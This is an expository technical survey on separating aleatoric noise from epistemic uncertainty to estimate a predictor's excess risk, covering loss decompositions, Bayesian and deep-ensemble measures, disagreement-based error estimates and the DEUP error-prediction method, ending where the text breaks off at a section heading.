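# Separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty to estimate a predictor's excess risk

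## What excess risk is and why held-out loss does not reveal it

Excess risk is the part of a predictor's expected error that a better predictor would avoid. A predictor is a model that maps an input to a prediction, such as a patient's record to a probability of readmission. Even a perfect predictor makes errors when the input does not determine the outcome, as with the next roll of a die. Researchers call this unavoidable part aleatoric uncertainty, or noise. The avoidable part reflects what the predictor has failed to learn, and many researchers class it as epistemic uncertainty, meaning uncertainty due to lack of knowledge. If the inputs carry the same information, more training data or a better model can reduce only the avoidable part.

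Testing a predictor on fresh data gives an estimate of its total loss, which is the sum of its excess risk and the loss that no predictor could avoid. Researchers disagree about how to estimate each part separately, and about whether there is always a single correct way to divide the total.

### Definitions

Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, set out the terms as follows. Write x for an input, y for its label and f for the predictor. A loss function ℓ(y, f(x)) scores how bad the prediction f(x) was once the label y is in. The same x can come with different labels on different occasions, with probabilities P(Y | X = x) that the learner does not know. The pointwise risk of f at x is its expected loss over those labels:

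R(f, x) = E[ ℓ(Y, f(x)) | X = x ]

Averaging this over inputs gives the total risk, R(f).

The Bayes predictor, f*, outputs at each x whichever prediction has the lowest expected loss there. Several predictions may tie for lowest, but they share the same pointwise risk, and that shared value is the noise, A(x) = R(f*, x). Excess risk is whatever remains:

ER(f, x) = R(f, x) − A(x)

Excess risk is never negative, and it is zero exactly where f does as well as the Bayes predictor. The Bayes predictor uses only x, so the amount of noise depends on what x includes.

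### The split for squared loss and log loss

Suppose first that the label is a number with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), and that the loss is the squared error. Write the error y − f(x) as (y − μ(x)) + (μ(x) − f(x)), square it, and average over y. The cross term vanishes because y − μ(x) averages to zero, which leaves

R(f, x) = σ²(x) + (f(x) − μ(x))²

The Bayes predictor outputs the label's mean. The label's variance is the noise, and the squared error of the predicted mean is the excess risk.

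For predictors that output probabilities the usual choice is log loss: minus the logarithm of the probability that the prediction gave to the label that occurred. It is zero for a correct prediction made with certainty and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Let p be the true label probabilities at x and q the predicted ones. The expected loss is −Σ p(y) log q(y), and adding and subtracting Σ p(y) log p(y) splits it in two:

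R(f, x) = −Σ p(y) log p(y) + Σ p(y) log( p(y)/q(y) ) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

H(p) is the entropy of the label, which is the average log loss of a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. KL(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the average extra loss from predicting q when the true probabilities are p, and it is zero only when q equals p. So under log loss, the Bayes predictor outputs the true probabilities, the noise is the entropy, and the excess risk is the KL divergence.

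*Predictive Uncertainty Quantification via Risk Decompositions for Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Kotelevskii and Panov, 2024) derives the same pattern for every loss under which the true probabilities are the unique best prediction. Each such loss corresponds to a convex function G. The noise is −G(p), and the excess risk is a Bregman divergence, the gap at p between G and its tangent at q.

Excess risk depends on the loss, so a figure for it means little unless the loss is specified. If a label has true probability 0.9 and a predictor gives it 0.6, the excess risk under log loss is 0.226 nats. Under a loss that only counts wrong guesses, it is zero, because the predictor already guesses the more likely label.

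### An example with two kinds of input

Half of all inputs have label 1 with probability 0.9, and the other half have it with probability 0.1. Each input contains enough information to identify its half, but a model that cannot tell the halves apart assigns label 1 a probability of 0.5 for every input.

The model's log loss is −ln 0.5 = 0.693 nats on every example, because it gives each label probability 0.5. The Bayes predictor would output 0.9 for one half and 0.1 for the other. It would lose −ln 0.9 = 0.105 nats nine times in ten and −ln 0.1 = 2.303 nats otherwise, for an average of 0.325. In squared loss, the noise is the variance of the label, 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the excess is (0.9 − 0.5)² = 0.16. By symmetry, these figures are the same for both halves.

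| | Expected loss of the model | Noise | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss (nats) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| Squared loss | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.16 |

(Some authors sum the squared error over both labels, which doubles the second row.) More than half of this model's loss is avoidable by either measure.

### What held-out loss can and cannot show

Held-out data are labeled examples that the developer keeps out of training. The average loss on them is an unbiased estimate of the total risk, and it becomes arbitrarily precise with enough examples. But it converges to the sum of the average noise and the average excess risk.

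If every label were instead a fair coin flip, the model that predicts 0.5 would be the Bayes predictor. Its excess risk would be zero, and all 0.693 nats of its loss would be noise. The held-out loss would still be 0.693 nats, as would the loss on every test point, so no statistic computed from the losses alone, such as their mean, spread or maximum, could distinguish this case from the previous example.

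Checking calibration does not distinguish the two worlds either. A predictor is calibrated if, among inputs with the same predicted probability, the event occurs with that frequency. In both worlds, half of the inputs with a prediction of 0.5 have label 1, so the model is perfectly calibrated. The worlds differ only in how the labels vary with the inputs, and detecting that difference requires looking for a pattern that the model missed.

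Excess risk is even harder to estimate from held-out loss at a single input, because ordinary datasets have only one label per input and therefore one loss. Even the Bayes predictor in the example sometimes has a loss of 2.303 nats, so one large loss may come from a bad prediction or an unlikely label. Kotelevskii and Panov regard pointwise risk as a natural measure of a model's error, but point out that nobody can compute it directly without knowing the true distribution.

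Held-out loss does show which of two predictors has the lower excess risk. The noise is the same for any two predictors that receive the same inputs, so it cancels when one subtracts their losses. If a rival model scored 0.500 nats on the same data, the model in the example would have at least 0.193 nats of excess risk, give or take sampling error. Its excess risk also cannot exceed its total loss of 0.693 nats, because under log loss the noise of a discrete label cannot be negative. That range is too wide to be much use to anyone who wants the actual amount. Lahlou and colleagues, whose method predicts a model's errors and subtracts the noise, use the total loss as an upper bound when they have no estimate of the noise. They suggest this mainly for ranking inputs when there is no reason to think the noise varies much between inputs.

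### Where excess risk comes from

The set of functions a learning algorithm searches, the finite sample of data it uses, and the point at which it stops can each contribute to excess risk.

The set of functions may not contain the Bayes predictor, which statisticians call misspecification. Suppose the model in the example can only output one constant for all inputs. The best constant is 0.5, and no number of additional labels would reduce its excess risk of 0.368 nats.

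Limited data cause a different kind of error. Suppose the model estimates a separate probability for each half from observed frequencies, and has seen ten labels from the 0.9 half, eight of them 1. It predicts 0.8 there, so its excess risk on that half is 0.037 nats, which tends toward zero as labels accumulate.

A network with enough capacity and plenty of data may still output 0.5 everywhere because training ended before it learned the pattern. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), a paper on the limits of optimizing AI systems toward a stated objective, treats this as a separate optimization error. It arises because the algorithm returns only an approximate solution with limited compute, and engineers often stop it early on purpose. The paper adds that some writers call the whole gap between the Bayes optimum and the trained model "inner misalignment".

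For total risk these contributions add up exactly. Let h* be the best function in the set, ĥ the function in the set that fits the training data best, and f the function that training actually returned. Then

R(f) − R(f*) = [R(h*) − R(f*)] + [R(ĥ) − R(h*)] + [R(f) − R(ĥ)]

where the brackets stand for the limits of the model class, of the data and of training, in that order. The training bracket can be negative, since a network that stops early sometimes does better on new data than one that fits its training set perfectly.

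In neural networks, error from the limits of the model is hard to separate from error due to finite data or training. Lahlou and colleagues, who group finite data and finite compute together as "approximation uncertainty", argue that the set of functions a network can reach depends on the optimizer, the stopping rule and the training data as well as the architecture. New examples in a region where the network is systematically wrong can therefore change what it is able to learn and remove error that looked like a fixed limit of the model. For any model, the size of the excess risk does not identify its cause. The model that always predicts 0.5 has an excess risk of 0.368 nats whether it is constant by design or is a large network whose training stopped too soon, and the two cases need different remedies.

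### Who wants the estimate

Excess risk is most directly useful for choosing what data to collect. Lahlou and colleagues have in mind active learning, where an algorithm picks which examples to send for labeling, as well as exploration in reinforcement learning and the search for good designs through costly experiments. Suppose labels are coin flips in one region of inputs and follow the unlearned 0.9/0.1 pattern in another. The 0.5 model loses 0.693 nats in both. It would learn nothing from labels in the coin-flip region, so an active learning algorithm that picks examples with high loss would waste a good share of its labeling budget there.

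Separating excess risk from noise also helps in deciding when a system should decline to answer. For a single decision with the current model, arguably only the total expected loss matters, because a bad forecast is equally bad whatever the cause. The separation matters for choosing what to do next. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (Vashurin, Seleznyov et al., 2026) matches each part of the loss to an action. A better predictor lowers the excess risk. Asking the user to clarify a vague question can lower some of the noise, and only abstaining avoids the rest.

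Some researchers also want to know how close a predictor is to the best possible one. The clearest case is Scientist AI, a proposed system that would estimate the probabilities of statements without pursuing goals of its own. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) rest part of their safety argument on a training objective with a unique optimum. A predictor at that optimum can give only one answer to each question, so it cannot choose answers for their effect on the world. The researchers concede that a trained network will fall short of the optimum, and they propose to estimate its errors with epistemic uncertainty quantification. The error bars would make a guardrail (a filter that rejects actions whose predicted probability of harm is too high) more cautious. They prefer to call the network's shortfall "computational uncertainty" because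 more computation reduces it, without any need for more real-world data.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give a later, more formal version of the argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, but they do not supply the estimate. They require an objective that equals zero only at the optimum, sort imperfect predictors into bands by loss, and argue that dangerous ones are rare within every band. They leave quantifying computational uncertainty to future work and list an explicit error estimator among the engineering directions.

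Their problem is similar to the one above, but the optimum in Scientist AI is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a prior and a fixed dataset. If the dataset were small, a predictor could match the posterior perfectly and still have excess risk in the sense defined here. Unlike ordinary log loss, whose minimum depends on an unknown amount of noise, their objective also has a known minimum, so its average would show how far the predictor is from the optimum. But an average over many questions does not give the error on one question, and a guardrail needs the error on the specific question it is evaluating.

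### Excess risk and "epistemic uncertainty"

According to Vashurin and colleagues, excess risk depends on the model, its training data and the training procedure, while the noise depends only on the process that generates the labels. Two models can therefore have different excess risk at the same input.

"Epistemic uncertainty" is a looser term, and Kotelevskii and Panov note that it still has no common strict definition. Lahlou and colleagues use it to mean excess risk, but Bayesian work, which keeps a distribution over plausible model parameters, mostly does not. In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* (2024), it is the mutual information between the label and the model's weights, roughly how much one would learn about the weights by seeing the label. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) gives the usual Bayesian formula for regression, the variance of the predicted mean across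 plausible parameters. *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) describes it as uncertainty about the output distribution caused by a finite training set.

These Bayesian quantities measure the spread among plausible models. One can compute them without knowing the true label probabilities, which makes them practical but also means they can differ from excess risk. For example, if the only models considered are constants, then with plenty of data every plausible constant is close to 0.5, so the spread is almost zero, but the excess risk is still 0.368 nats.

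## The view that disagreement among models measures what is not known

Bayesian researchers have good reason to measure the spread among plausible models, because it equals the excess risk on average if their assumptions hold. It also gives a separate figure for every input, which held-out loss cannot do. The developer does not have to train a second model on the errors of the first, or collect extra labels.

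### Posteriors and second-order distributions

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of a model's parameters. After seeing training data, the learner shifts weight toward the values that make the observed labels likely, which gives the posterior. To predict a new label, the learner averages the predictions of all parameter values, weighted by the posterior. This average is called the posterior predictive distribution.

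In the earlier case, eight of ten labels from one kind of input were 1. The only parameter is the probability of label 1. If the learner's prior treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, the posterior peaks at 0.8, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.12. The posterior predictive probability of label 1 is the posterior mean, 0.75. With 80 ones in 100 labels, the posterior still peaks at 0.8, but its standard deviation is only 0.04.

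A second-order distribution is a distribution over label distributions. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) treats it as a description of what the learner knows about one input. The more concentrated it is, the surer the learner is of the true label probabilities. Someone who knows that a coin is fair and someone who knows nothing about it may both predict a 0.5 probability of heads, but the first person's second-order distribution has a spike at 0.5 and the other's is flat from 0 to 1.

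Nobody can compute a neural network's posterior exactly, so developers approximate it. Jain and Bates (2025) describe the most popular substitute, the deep ensemble, in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*. The developer trains one architecture several times on the same data, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the examples. The average of the members' predictions stands in for the posterior predictive distribution, and their scatter for the second-order distribution.

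Monte Carlo dropout needs only one training run. Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step, and developers normally disable it once training ends. In Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on, run the same input through the network many times, and treat each output as the prediction of a different model from the posterior. A third approach, variational inference, replaces the posterior with the closest distribution from some simpler family. Futami (2025), in *Epistemic Uncertainty and Excess Risk in Variational Inference*, derives relationships between excess risk and the usual spread measures for variational inference.

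All of these are rough substitutes. Wimmer and colleagues point out that deep ensembles usually have only five to ten members because training them takes so much compute. A sample that small will tend to miss the less likely parts of the second-order distribution, and they expect the estimate of epistemic uncertainty to be degraded most.

### Splitting the ensemble's uncertainty

Let q₁, …, q_M be the label probabilities that M ensemble members predict at one input, and let q̄ be their average. The entropy of the average splits into two parts:

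H(q̄) = (1/M) Σ H(q_m) + (1/M) Σ KL(q_m‖q̄)

The left side is the total uncertainty about the label. The first term on the right is the average entropy of the members' predictions, which serves as the estimate of noise. The second is the average divergence of those predictions from their mean. It equals the mutual information between the label and the choice of member, which is the average reduction in uncertainty about the label from learning which member was right. This term is zero when all members predict the same probabilities, and Bayesian researchers use it as the measure of epistemic uncertainty.

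Suppose one member of a two-model ensemble gives label 1 a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1. The average is 0.5, with an entropy of 0.693 nats. Each member's prediction has an entropy of 0.325 nats, so the mutual information is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats. If both members had said 0.5, the average and its entropy would be the same, but the mutual information would be zero and all 0.693 nats would count as noise. The ensemble therefore provides a way to distinguish random labels from a pattern that has not yet been learned, which the losses of a single model cannot do.

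In regression, each member predicts a mean μ_m and a variance σ²_m for a numerical label, and the split uses variances:

total variance = (average of σ²_m) + (variance of μ_m across members)

If one ensemble member forecasts a temperature of 18 degrees and another forecasts 22, each with a variance of 4, the noise (the average variance) is 4 and the disagreement (the variance of the two means) is also 4, for a total variance of 8. The formula also works for labels of 0 and 1. If the two members give label 1 probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the noise is 0.09 and the disagreement is 0.16, for a total of 0.25.

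### Why disagreement can equal excess risk

The figures 0.368 and 0.16 equal the excess risks of the model that always predicted 0.5 in the earlier example. This equality follows from a short derivation.

Suppose the true label probabilities at an input are q_θ, where θ is a draw from the learner's posterior, and the learner predicts the average q̄. The excess log loss is then KL(q_θ‖q̄). Its average over the posterior is

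E[KL(q_θ‖q̄)] = E[Σ q_θ(y) log q_θ(y)] − E[Σ q_θ(y) log q̄(y)]

The first term is minus the average entropy of the plausible models. In the second, log q̄(y) does not depend on θ, so averaging q_θ(y) simply gives q̄(y), and the term together with its minus sign becomes the entropy of q̄. So

E[KL(q_θ‖q̄)] = H(q̄) − E[H(q_θ)]

The right side is the mutual information, and the step involves no approximation. The same argument works for squared loss, where the expected excess risk of the averaged prediction is the variance of the plausible means.

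Any prediction r other than the average q̄ does worse, because its expected excess log loss is the mutual information plus KL(q̄‖r). So a learner with these beliefs should predict q̄, and the mutual information is the lowest expected excess risk the learner can reach.

The result holds on average over the posterior, and the excess risk in a particular case can be far from that average. Suppose nine of ten members predict 0.9 and the tenth predicts 0.1. The average prediction is 0.82 and the mutual information is 0.146 nats. The excess risk of the average prediction is 0.025 nats if the nine are right and 1.238 nats if the tenth is right. Weighting these two values nine to one gives the mutual information, 0.146 nats.

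### Minimum excess risk

Xu and Raginsky (2020), in *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning*, turn this into a general theory. They compare two ideal forecasters. One sees the input and n training examples and makes the best possible use of them. The other also knows the true parameters. The minimum excess risk is the difference between their expected losses:

minimum excess risk = R(Y | X, Zⁿ) − R(Y | X, W)

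Here Zⁿ is the training data, W is the parameters, and R is the lowest expected loss that any rule can achieve with the given information. The minimum excess risk is the part of the loss that comes from not knowing W, and it does not depend on a learning algorithm. The second term is the noise. Under log loss, the minimum excess risk equals the mutual information between the label and the parameters, given the input and the training data. It is an average over inputs, datasets and true parameters, whereas an ensemble gives a separate estimate for each input.

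Xu and Raginsky prove that the minimum excess risk never rises as data accumulate, because a forecaster with one more example could always ignore it. They count this as an advantage over an earlier definition of epistemic uncertainty, which left out the observed data and so could not shrink as more arrived. For smooth models with d parameters, they show that the minimum excess risk under log loss falls about as fast as d/(2n), where n is the number of training examples. In the example with one unknown probability, the mutual information is 0.039 nats after ten labels and 0.005 after a hundred, close to the 0.05 and 0.005 that the formula gives. The formula applies when n is large compared with d, which is not the case for a network with more parameters than training examples.

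Mutual information also bounds the excess risk under other losses. Xu and Raginsky show that, for a loss that counts wrong guesses, the minimum excess risk is at most the square root of half the mutual information. If the learner gives equal belief to probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, it guesses wrong half the time, while a forecaster who knew the true probability would be wrong a tenth of the time. The excess is 0.4, and the bound is 0.43. For squared loss with labels between −b and b, the bound is 2b² times the mutual information. Xu and Raginsky left lower bounds as an open problem. *Rate-Distortion Analysis of Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning* (2021) takes up that problem by treating learning as data compression.

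All of this depends on the model being correctly specified. Xu and Raginsky assume that the true parameters are drawn from the learner's prior and that the data are then generated from the learner's model with those parameters. If the true label probabilities lie outside the model family, no value of θ gives those probabilities, and the derivation fails at its first line. The learner in the earlier example that considers only constants fails for this reason, and ensembles can fail in a similar way when their members share a mistake.

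Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, write down the missing piece. They reverse the usual scoring: labels come from the models' own predictions, and the true probabilities p take the part of the forecast. The expected log loss then has three terms:

expected loss = KL(q̄‖p) + mutual information + average entropy of the models

They call the first term bias and the second variance. The last two terms depend only on the models, but the bias also depends on the true probabilities, so it can't be computed in practice. Suppose the true probability is 0.9. If an ensemble's two members predict 0.9 and 0.1, the terms are 0.511, 0.368 and 0.325 nats. If both members predict 0.5, the terms are 0.511, 0 and 0.693 nats. The bias is the same because both ensembles have the same average prediction. The excess risk, in the sense used here, is 0.368 nats for both ensembles.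 It differs from the bias because the bias uses the divergence from the prediction to the truth, rather than from the truth to the prediction. The mutual information equals the excess risk for the first ensemble but is 0 for the second.

### Mutual information as one of several estimates

Mutual information is one of several ways to estimate excess risk from an ensemble. *From Risk to Uncertainty* (Kotelevskii, Kondratyev and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the work by Kotelevskii and Panov, derives a family of measures from one recipe. Excess risk depends on the true probabilities and the predicted ones. For each of the two, one can either use every member in turn and average the resulting risks, or average the members first and insert q̄ into the formula, which gives four combinations. Under log loss, an ensemble with members at 0.9 and 0.1 gives the following figures.

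| Stands in for the truth | Makes the prediction | Name of the estimate | Value (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each member in turn | Each member in turn | Expected pairwise KL divergence | 0.879 |
| Each member in turn | The average | Mutual information | 0.368 |
| The average | Each member in turn | Reverse mutual information | 0.511 |
| The average | The average | (none) | 0 |

The first estimate is always the sum of the next two, which is why Kotelevskii and Panov describe mutual information as only a part of the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Mutual information captures the expected excess risk of the averaged prediction. If the developer deploys one member at random, and the truth is an independent draw from the same ensemble, the expected excess risk is the full 0.879 nats. Averaging lowers it by 0.511 nats. So a developer who deploys a single network and uses an ensemble only to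 estimate its uncertainty should expect more excess risk than the mutual information indicates, even if every Bayesian assumption holds.

The same method gives other measures when applied to other losses. With squared loss, the divergence is symmetric, so the two middle estimates both equal the variance across members, and the pairwise estimate is twice that variance. *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues, 2025) sorts measures in much the same way, by which model makes the prediction and how one approximates the truth. Vashurin and colleagues use the mutual-information version in their decomposition.

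Kotelevskii and Panov show that none of the four estimates is an upper or a lower bound on the true excess risk, and they do not recommend one for all purposes. They also show that the best choice at an input depends on whether the ensemble overestimates or underestimates the total risk there, which nobody knows in advance.

They are more confident about the noise, arguing that if the model can represent the true parameters, the members' average entropy is an upper bound on the noise, and a tighter one than the entropy of the averaged prediction. But their proof assumes that every member has at least as much entropy as the truth, and a member that is confident and wrong has less. If the label is a fair coin flip and two members predict heads with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, their average entropy is 0.325 nats, while the noise is 0.693 nats. Wimmer and colleagues, who also object to mutual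 information on axiomatic grounds, conclude instead that the average entropy is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true noise, because the learner's ignorance distorts the noise estimate as well.

### What deep ensembles measure

Deep ensembles do not fit easily into this theory, because their members are trained on the same data and differ only in their random seeds, which have no role in a Bayesian posterior. Jain and Bates try to explain why ensembles work anyway, using a frequentist view in which the true parameters are fixed and the training data are random.

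They first show what mutual information looks like when the model is correctly specified and data are plentiful. For a label with two values and a true probability p, it is approximately

V / (2p(1 − p))

where V is the variance of the predicted probability over repeated draws of the training set. For a single unknown probability estimated from n labels, V is p(1 − p)/n, which gives 1/2n, in agreement with Xu and Raginsky's rate. The formula also shows that a given amount of scatter matters more when the label is nearly certain. A standard deviation of 0.03 in the prediction is worth about five times as many nats at p = 0.95 as at p = 0.5.

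Since V is an ordinary sampling variance, Jain and Bates can estimate it with the bootstrap, a standard method for simulating new datasets from an existing one. They give every training example a random weight, refit the model, and repeat this many times. They then treat the refitted models as an ensemble and compute its mutual information. They prove that the ratio of this estimate to the Bayesian mutual information tends to one as data accumulate, if the model is correctly specified and some technical conditions hold.

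Each refit of a neural network also uses its own random seed. The bootstrap estimate therefore has two parts, one from reweighting the data and one from the seed, and a deep ensemble should capture only the seed part. Jain and Bates measured both parts on four tasks. For the image dataset CIFAR-10, they trained ten networks on the full data and another ten on each of ten reweighted versions. They did the same with ensembles of four on the much larger ImageNet, and with ensembles of ten on 900 photographs of skin lesions and on 120,000 news articles. The second column below compares the data part with the seed part, and the third compares the deep ensemble's estimate with the seed part. Both comparisons are slopes of lines fitted across test points.

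| Task | Data part relative to seed part | Deep ensemble relative to seed part | Rank correlation of deep ensemble and seed part |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Skin lesions | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| News articles | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

The seed accounted for the larger part of the bootstrap estimate on every task, and deep ensembles recovered most of that part. Jain and Bates conclude that deep ensembles succeed because they capture the larger part of an estimate that is correct in the limit. A rough calculation from the slopes puts the deep ensemble's estimate at nearly 80 percent of the full bootstrap estimate on CIFAR-10 and a little over half on the skin lesions, the task with the least data. An ensemble that varies only the seed may therefore understate uncertainty most when training data are scarce.

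The link to the Bayesian quantity is weaker than that conclusion implies. The proof treats each refit as the exact best fit to the reweighted data, and a unique best fit does not depend on a seed. The proof therefore covers variation due to the data, while the experiments show that deep ensembles capture variation due to the seed. Jain and Bates acknowledge that correct specification and uniquely determined parameters are doubtful assumptions for deep networks, and that a large-sample result may mean little when data are scarce.

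The experiments suggest that much of the disagreement among networks comes from the randomness of training, which a developer can reduce by averaging more networks. Jain and Bates therefore advise that a larger ensemble may sometimes lower uncertainty more than additional data would. One of the main uses of an excess-risk estimate is choosing which new labels to collect, but this kind of disagreement is a poor guide to where they would help.

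### Disagreement as an estimate of test error

The most striking evidence for disagreement as a measure concerns total error. In *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, Jiang and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of image classifiers with the same architecture, settings and data but different random seeds. They counted how often the two networks chose different labels for a test image, which doesn't require knowing the correct label. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of photographed house numbers, the disagreement rate was about equal to the networks' test error.

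Earlier work by Nakkiran and Bansal found that two networks trained on independent datasets disagree at a rate close to their test error. The disagreement rate also stayed close to the test error when both networks were trained on the same examples. This is surprising because one would expect such networks to share many of their mistakes and so agree much more often.

Jiang and colleagues explain the match by calibration. When a very large number of networks are trained with different seeds, each label receives some share of their votes. The votes are calibrated if labels that receive a given share are correct in that same share of cases. The theory needs this to hold only for all labels pooled together, but the pool must include every label, so the usual check on a model's top prediction is not enough. If the votes are calibrated, the expected disagreement between two networks equals the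 expected error of one.

Suppose that on every image in some set, 90 percent of the networks vote for one label and 10 percent for another. Two random networks disagree with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. If the majority label is correct for 90 percent of the images and the minority label is correct for the rest, a random network is wrong with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, which is also 0.18. If the majority label is correct for only 60 percent, the error rises to 0.42 but the disagreement is still 0.18. Jiang and colleagues prove that the gap between error and disagreement is at most a measure of how badly calibrated the votes are.

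Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, accept the mathematics but doubt its practical value. They restate the expected disagreement as the error that the ensemble would have if its vote shares were the true label probabilities. The calibration required is so strong that the equality of disagreement and error follows almost immediately. The same statement holds for the probabilities of a single network, so no ensemble is needed.

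Kirsch and Gal mainly object that the method is circular. It is meant to estimate error on new data without labels, but one can trust the estimate only if the votes are calibrated on those data, and checking that requires labels. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to the final version of their paper after seeing a draft of the note. They had also reported early evidence that the equality roughly holds under some changes in the kind of image. Kirsch and Gal reply that one cannot assume calibration carries over. In their experiments, deep ensembles were less well calibrated the more their members disagreed, even on data like the training set, so the estimate is least reliable on the inputs where a warning would matter most.

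Kirsch and Gal also object that the disagreement rate measures total uncertainty, which includes both noise and ignorance. Suppose the labels are fair coin flips, and each network memorizes its training labels and in effect guesses on new inputs. Two networks then disagree half the time and each is wrong half the time, so the disagreement rate equals the error rate. But the Bayes predictor is also wrong half the time, so the excess error is zero. Computing the mutual information from these votes would not separate noise from ignorance. A single vote has no entropy, so all 0.693 nats would count as epistemic, even though the average vote of 0.5 is the true probability.

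## Predicting a model's errors and subtracting the noise

When all plausible models make the same mistake, their disagreement is zero, but the mistake still raises the loss on new data. Lahlou and colleagues therefore train a second model to predict the first model's expected loss at each input. Their method, Direct Epistemic Uncertainty Prediction (DEUP), then subtracts an estimate of the noise from this prediction to estimate the excess risk.

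Lahlou and colleagues justify the method by arguing that a measure of epistemic uncertainty should include all the error a learner could still correct, including the systematic error of a misspecified model, which the spread of a posterior leaves out. They consider misspecification usual in practice, even for large networks.

The DEUP paper illustrates the problem with a Gaussian process, a Bayesian model that keeps a distribution over smooth curves and gives a standard deviation at every input. The model was fitted to points from the two ends of an interval, with none in the middle half. In that gap, the true curve ran well outside the band given by the standard deviation. A second Gaussian process, fitted after five more points were added, had a standard deviation close to zero everywhere, and its output didn't show how much the first had underestimated its error in the gap. DEUP learned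 from the observed errors how large the error tended to be at a given standard deviation, and its estimates for the gap were more reasonable.

### Fitting the error predictor

With a fixed dataset, the procedure has four steps:

1. Train the predictor f, keeping K labeled examples out of training as a validation set.
2. Compute the loss ℓᵢ = ℓ(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) on each validation example.
3. Fit a regression model e to the pairs (xᵢ, ℓᵢ), using squared error as the objective.
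4. Return u(x) = e(x) − a(x), where a(x) is an estimate of the noise at x.

The squared error in step 3 matters because predicting the mean loss at x minimizes it. That mean is the pointwise risk R(f, x), so with enough data and a flexible enough model, e(x) approaches R(f, x). If a(x) is also right, u(x) is the excess risk.

With only one loss per input, the error predictor has to pool many similar inputs. Suppose a label has true probability 0.9 and f gives it 0.81. The loss is 0.21 nats nine times in ten and 1.66 nats otherwise, with a standard deviation of 0.435 nats. Estimating the average loss with a standard error of 0.01 nats takes about 1,900 such validation examples.

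The error predictor has to be trained on f's losses on examples that f did not train on. A network that has memorized its training labels has almost no loss on them, so an error predictor trained on those losses would predict almost no loss anywhere. Lahlou and colleagues make this criticism of earlier work on loss prediction, including Yoo and Kweon's 2019 method for active learning. The validation examples can also come from a somewhat different distribution than the training set, which lets the error predictor learn how f fails on unfamiliar inputs.

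### Three ways to handle the noise

The simplest case is a process without noise, such as a computer simulation that always returns the same output for the same input. Then a(x) is zero and e(x) is already an estimate of the excess risk.

The second option is to measure the same input several times. Under squared loss, the noise is the variance of the label. The variance of K independent outcomes at x around their own average is, on average, (K − 1)/K of the true variance, because that average lies closer to the outcomes than the true mean does. Multiplying by K/(K − 1) removes the bias. With two outcomes, the corrected estimate is ½(y₁ − y₂)², so readings of 18 and 22 degrees give 8 instead of the uncorrected 4. A single estimate is very unreliable, but a regression model fitted to many of them gives a usable a(x). Biologists often repeat an assay for this purpose, and a laboratory may already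 know the margin of error of its instruments. The correction is specific to squared loss, and estimating an entropy from repeated labels is harder.

The third option is to ignore the noise and rank inputs by e(x), an upper bound on the excess risk. This assumes that the noise varies little from input to input. Lahlou and colleagues point out that people who use the total variance or entropy of a Bayesian prediction as epistemic uncertainty make the same assumption without stating it. The ranking fails when the noise varies. If one label is a fair coin flip and f gives it 0.5, the risk is 0.693 nats and the excess is zero. If another label has true probability 0.9 and f gives it 0.6, the risk is only 0.551 nats but the excess is 0.226. An algorithm that ranked by e(x) would choose the coin flip for labeling first.

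### When the main model keeps changing

Lahlou and colleagues designed DEUP mainly for learners that choose their own data. Such a learner picks an input, obtains its label, adds the pair to the training set, retrains and repeats. This makes the error predictor's targets unstable. If f has a large error at some input, the error mostly disappears once the learner has trained on that input, but the error predictor's training data still contains the old value. An error predictor that takes only x as input will therefore keep directing the search back to that input, although there is little left to learn there.

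In principle, the error at x depends on both x and the dataset that f learned from, so the error predictor should receive both. It could then train on every combination of a newly acquired point and an earlier version of f that had not yet seen it. A hundred acquisitions would give 5,050 such combinations and require the learner to store a hundred models. Lahlou and colleagues make two simplifications. They use each new point only once, to test the model that existed just before the point joined the training set, which gives a hundred examples. And they replace the dataset with a few numbers that describe how it relates to x:

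- the logarithm of an estimated density, which is high where the training data are plentiful;
- the logarithm of a model variance, from a Gaussian process or an ensemble;
- a bit that records whether x is in the training set.

The error predictor may also receive x itself. Its other features change with the training data. When the learner adds a point, the density there rises and the variance falls, so a rule such as "errors are large where data are sparse" stays valid even though the errors have changed. The membership bit lets the error predictor also learn from training losses that errors are small at points f has already seen. This holds when labels have no noise, but with noisy labels, a small loss on a memorized label does not imply a small loss on a new label at the same input.

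A new learner has no record of past errors, so the procedure can create one by cross-validation. It splits the initial data into K equal parts, uses all but one to train a temporary model and compute the features, and records the losses on the part left out. It repeats this with new splits until there are enough examples. In the optimization experiments, K was two, and each initial point supplied four examples, two as a training point and two as a held-out one. Lahlou and colleagues found this step important because they started with so few points, and it meant DEUP needed no separate validation set. They estimate that DEUP, including the density and variance models, takes about as much computation as training an ensemble of five networks.

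In many applications of DEUP, the error predictor takes disagreement as an input, in the form of a variance feature, and learns how much error usually goes with it. DEUP is therefore not strictly an alternative to disagreement.

### The original experiments
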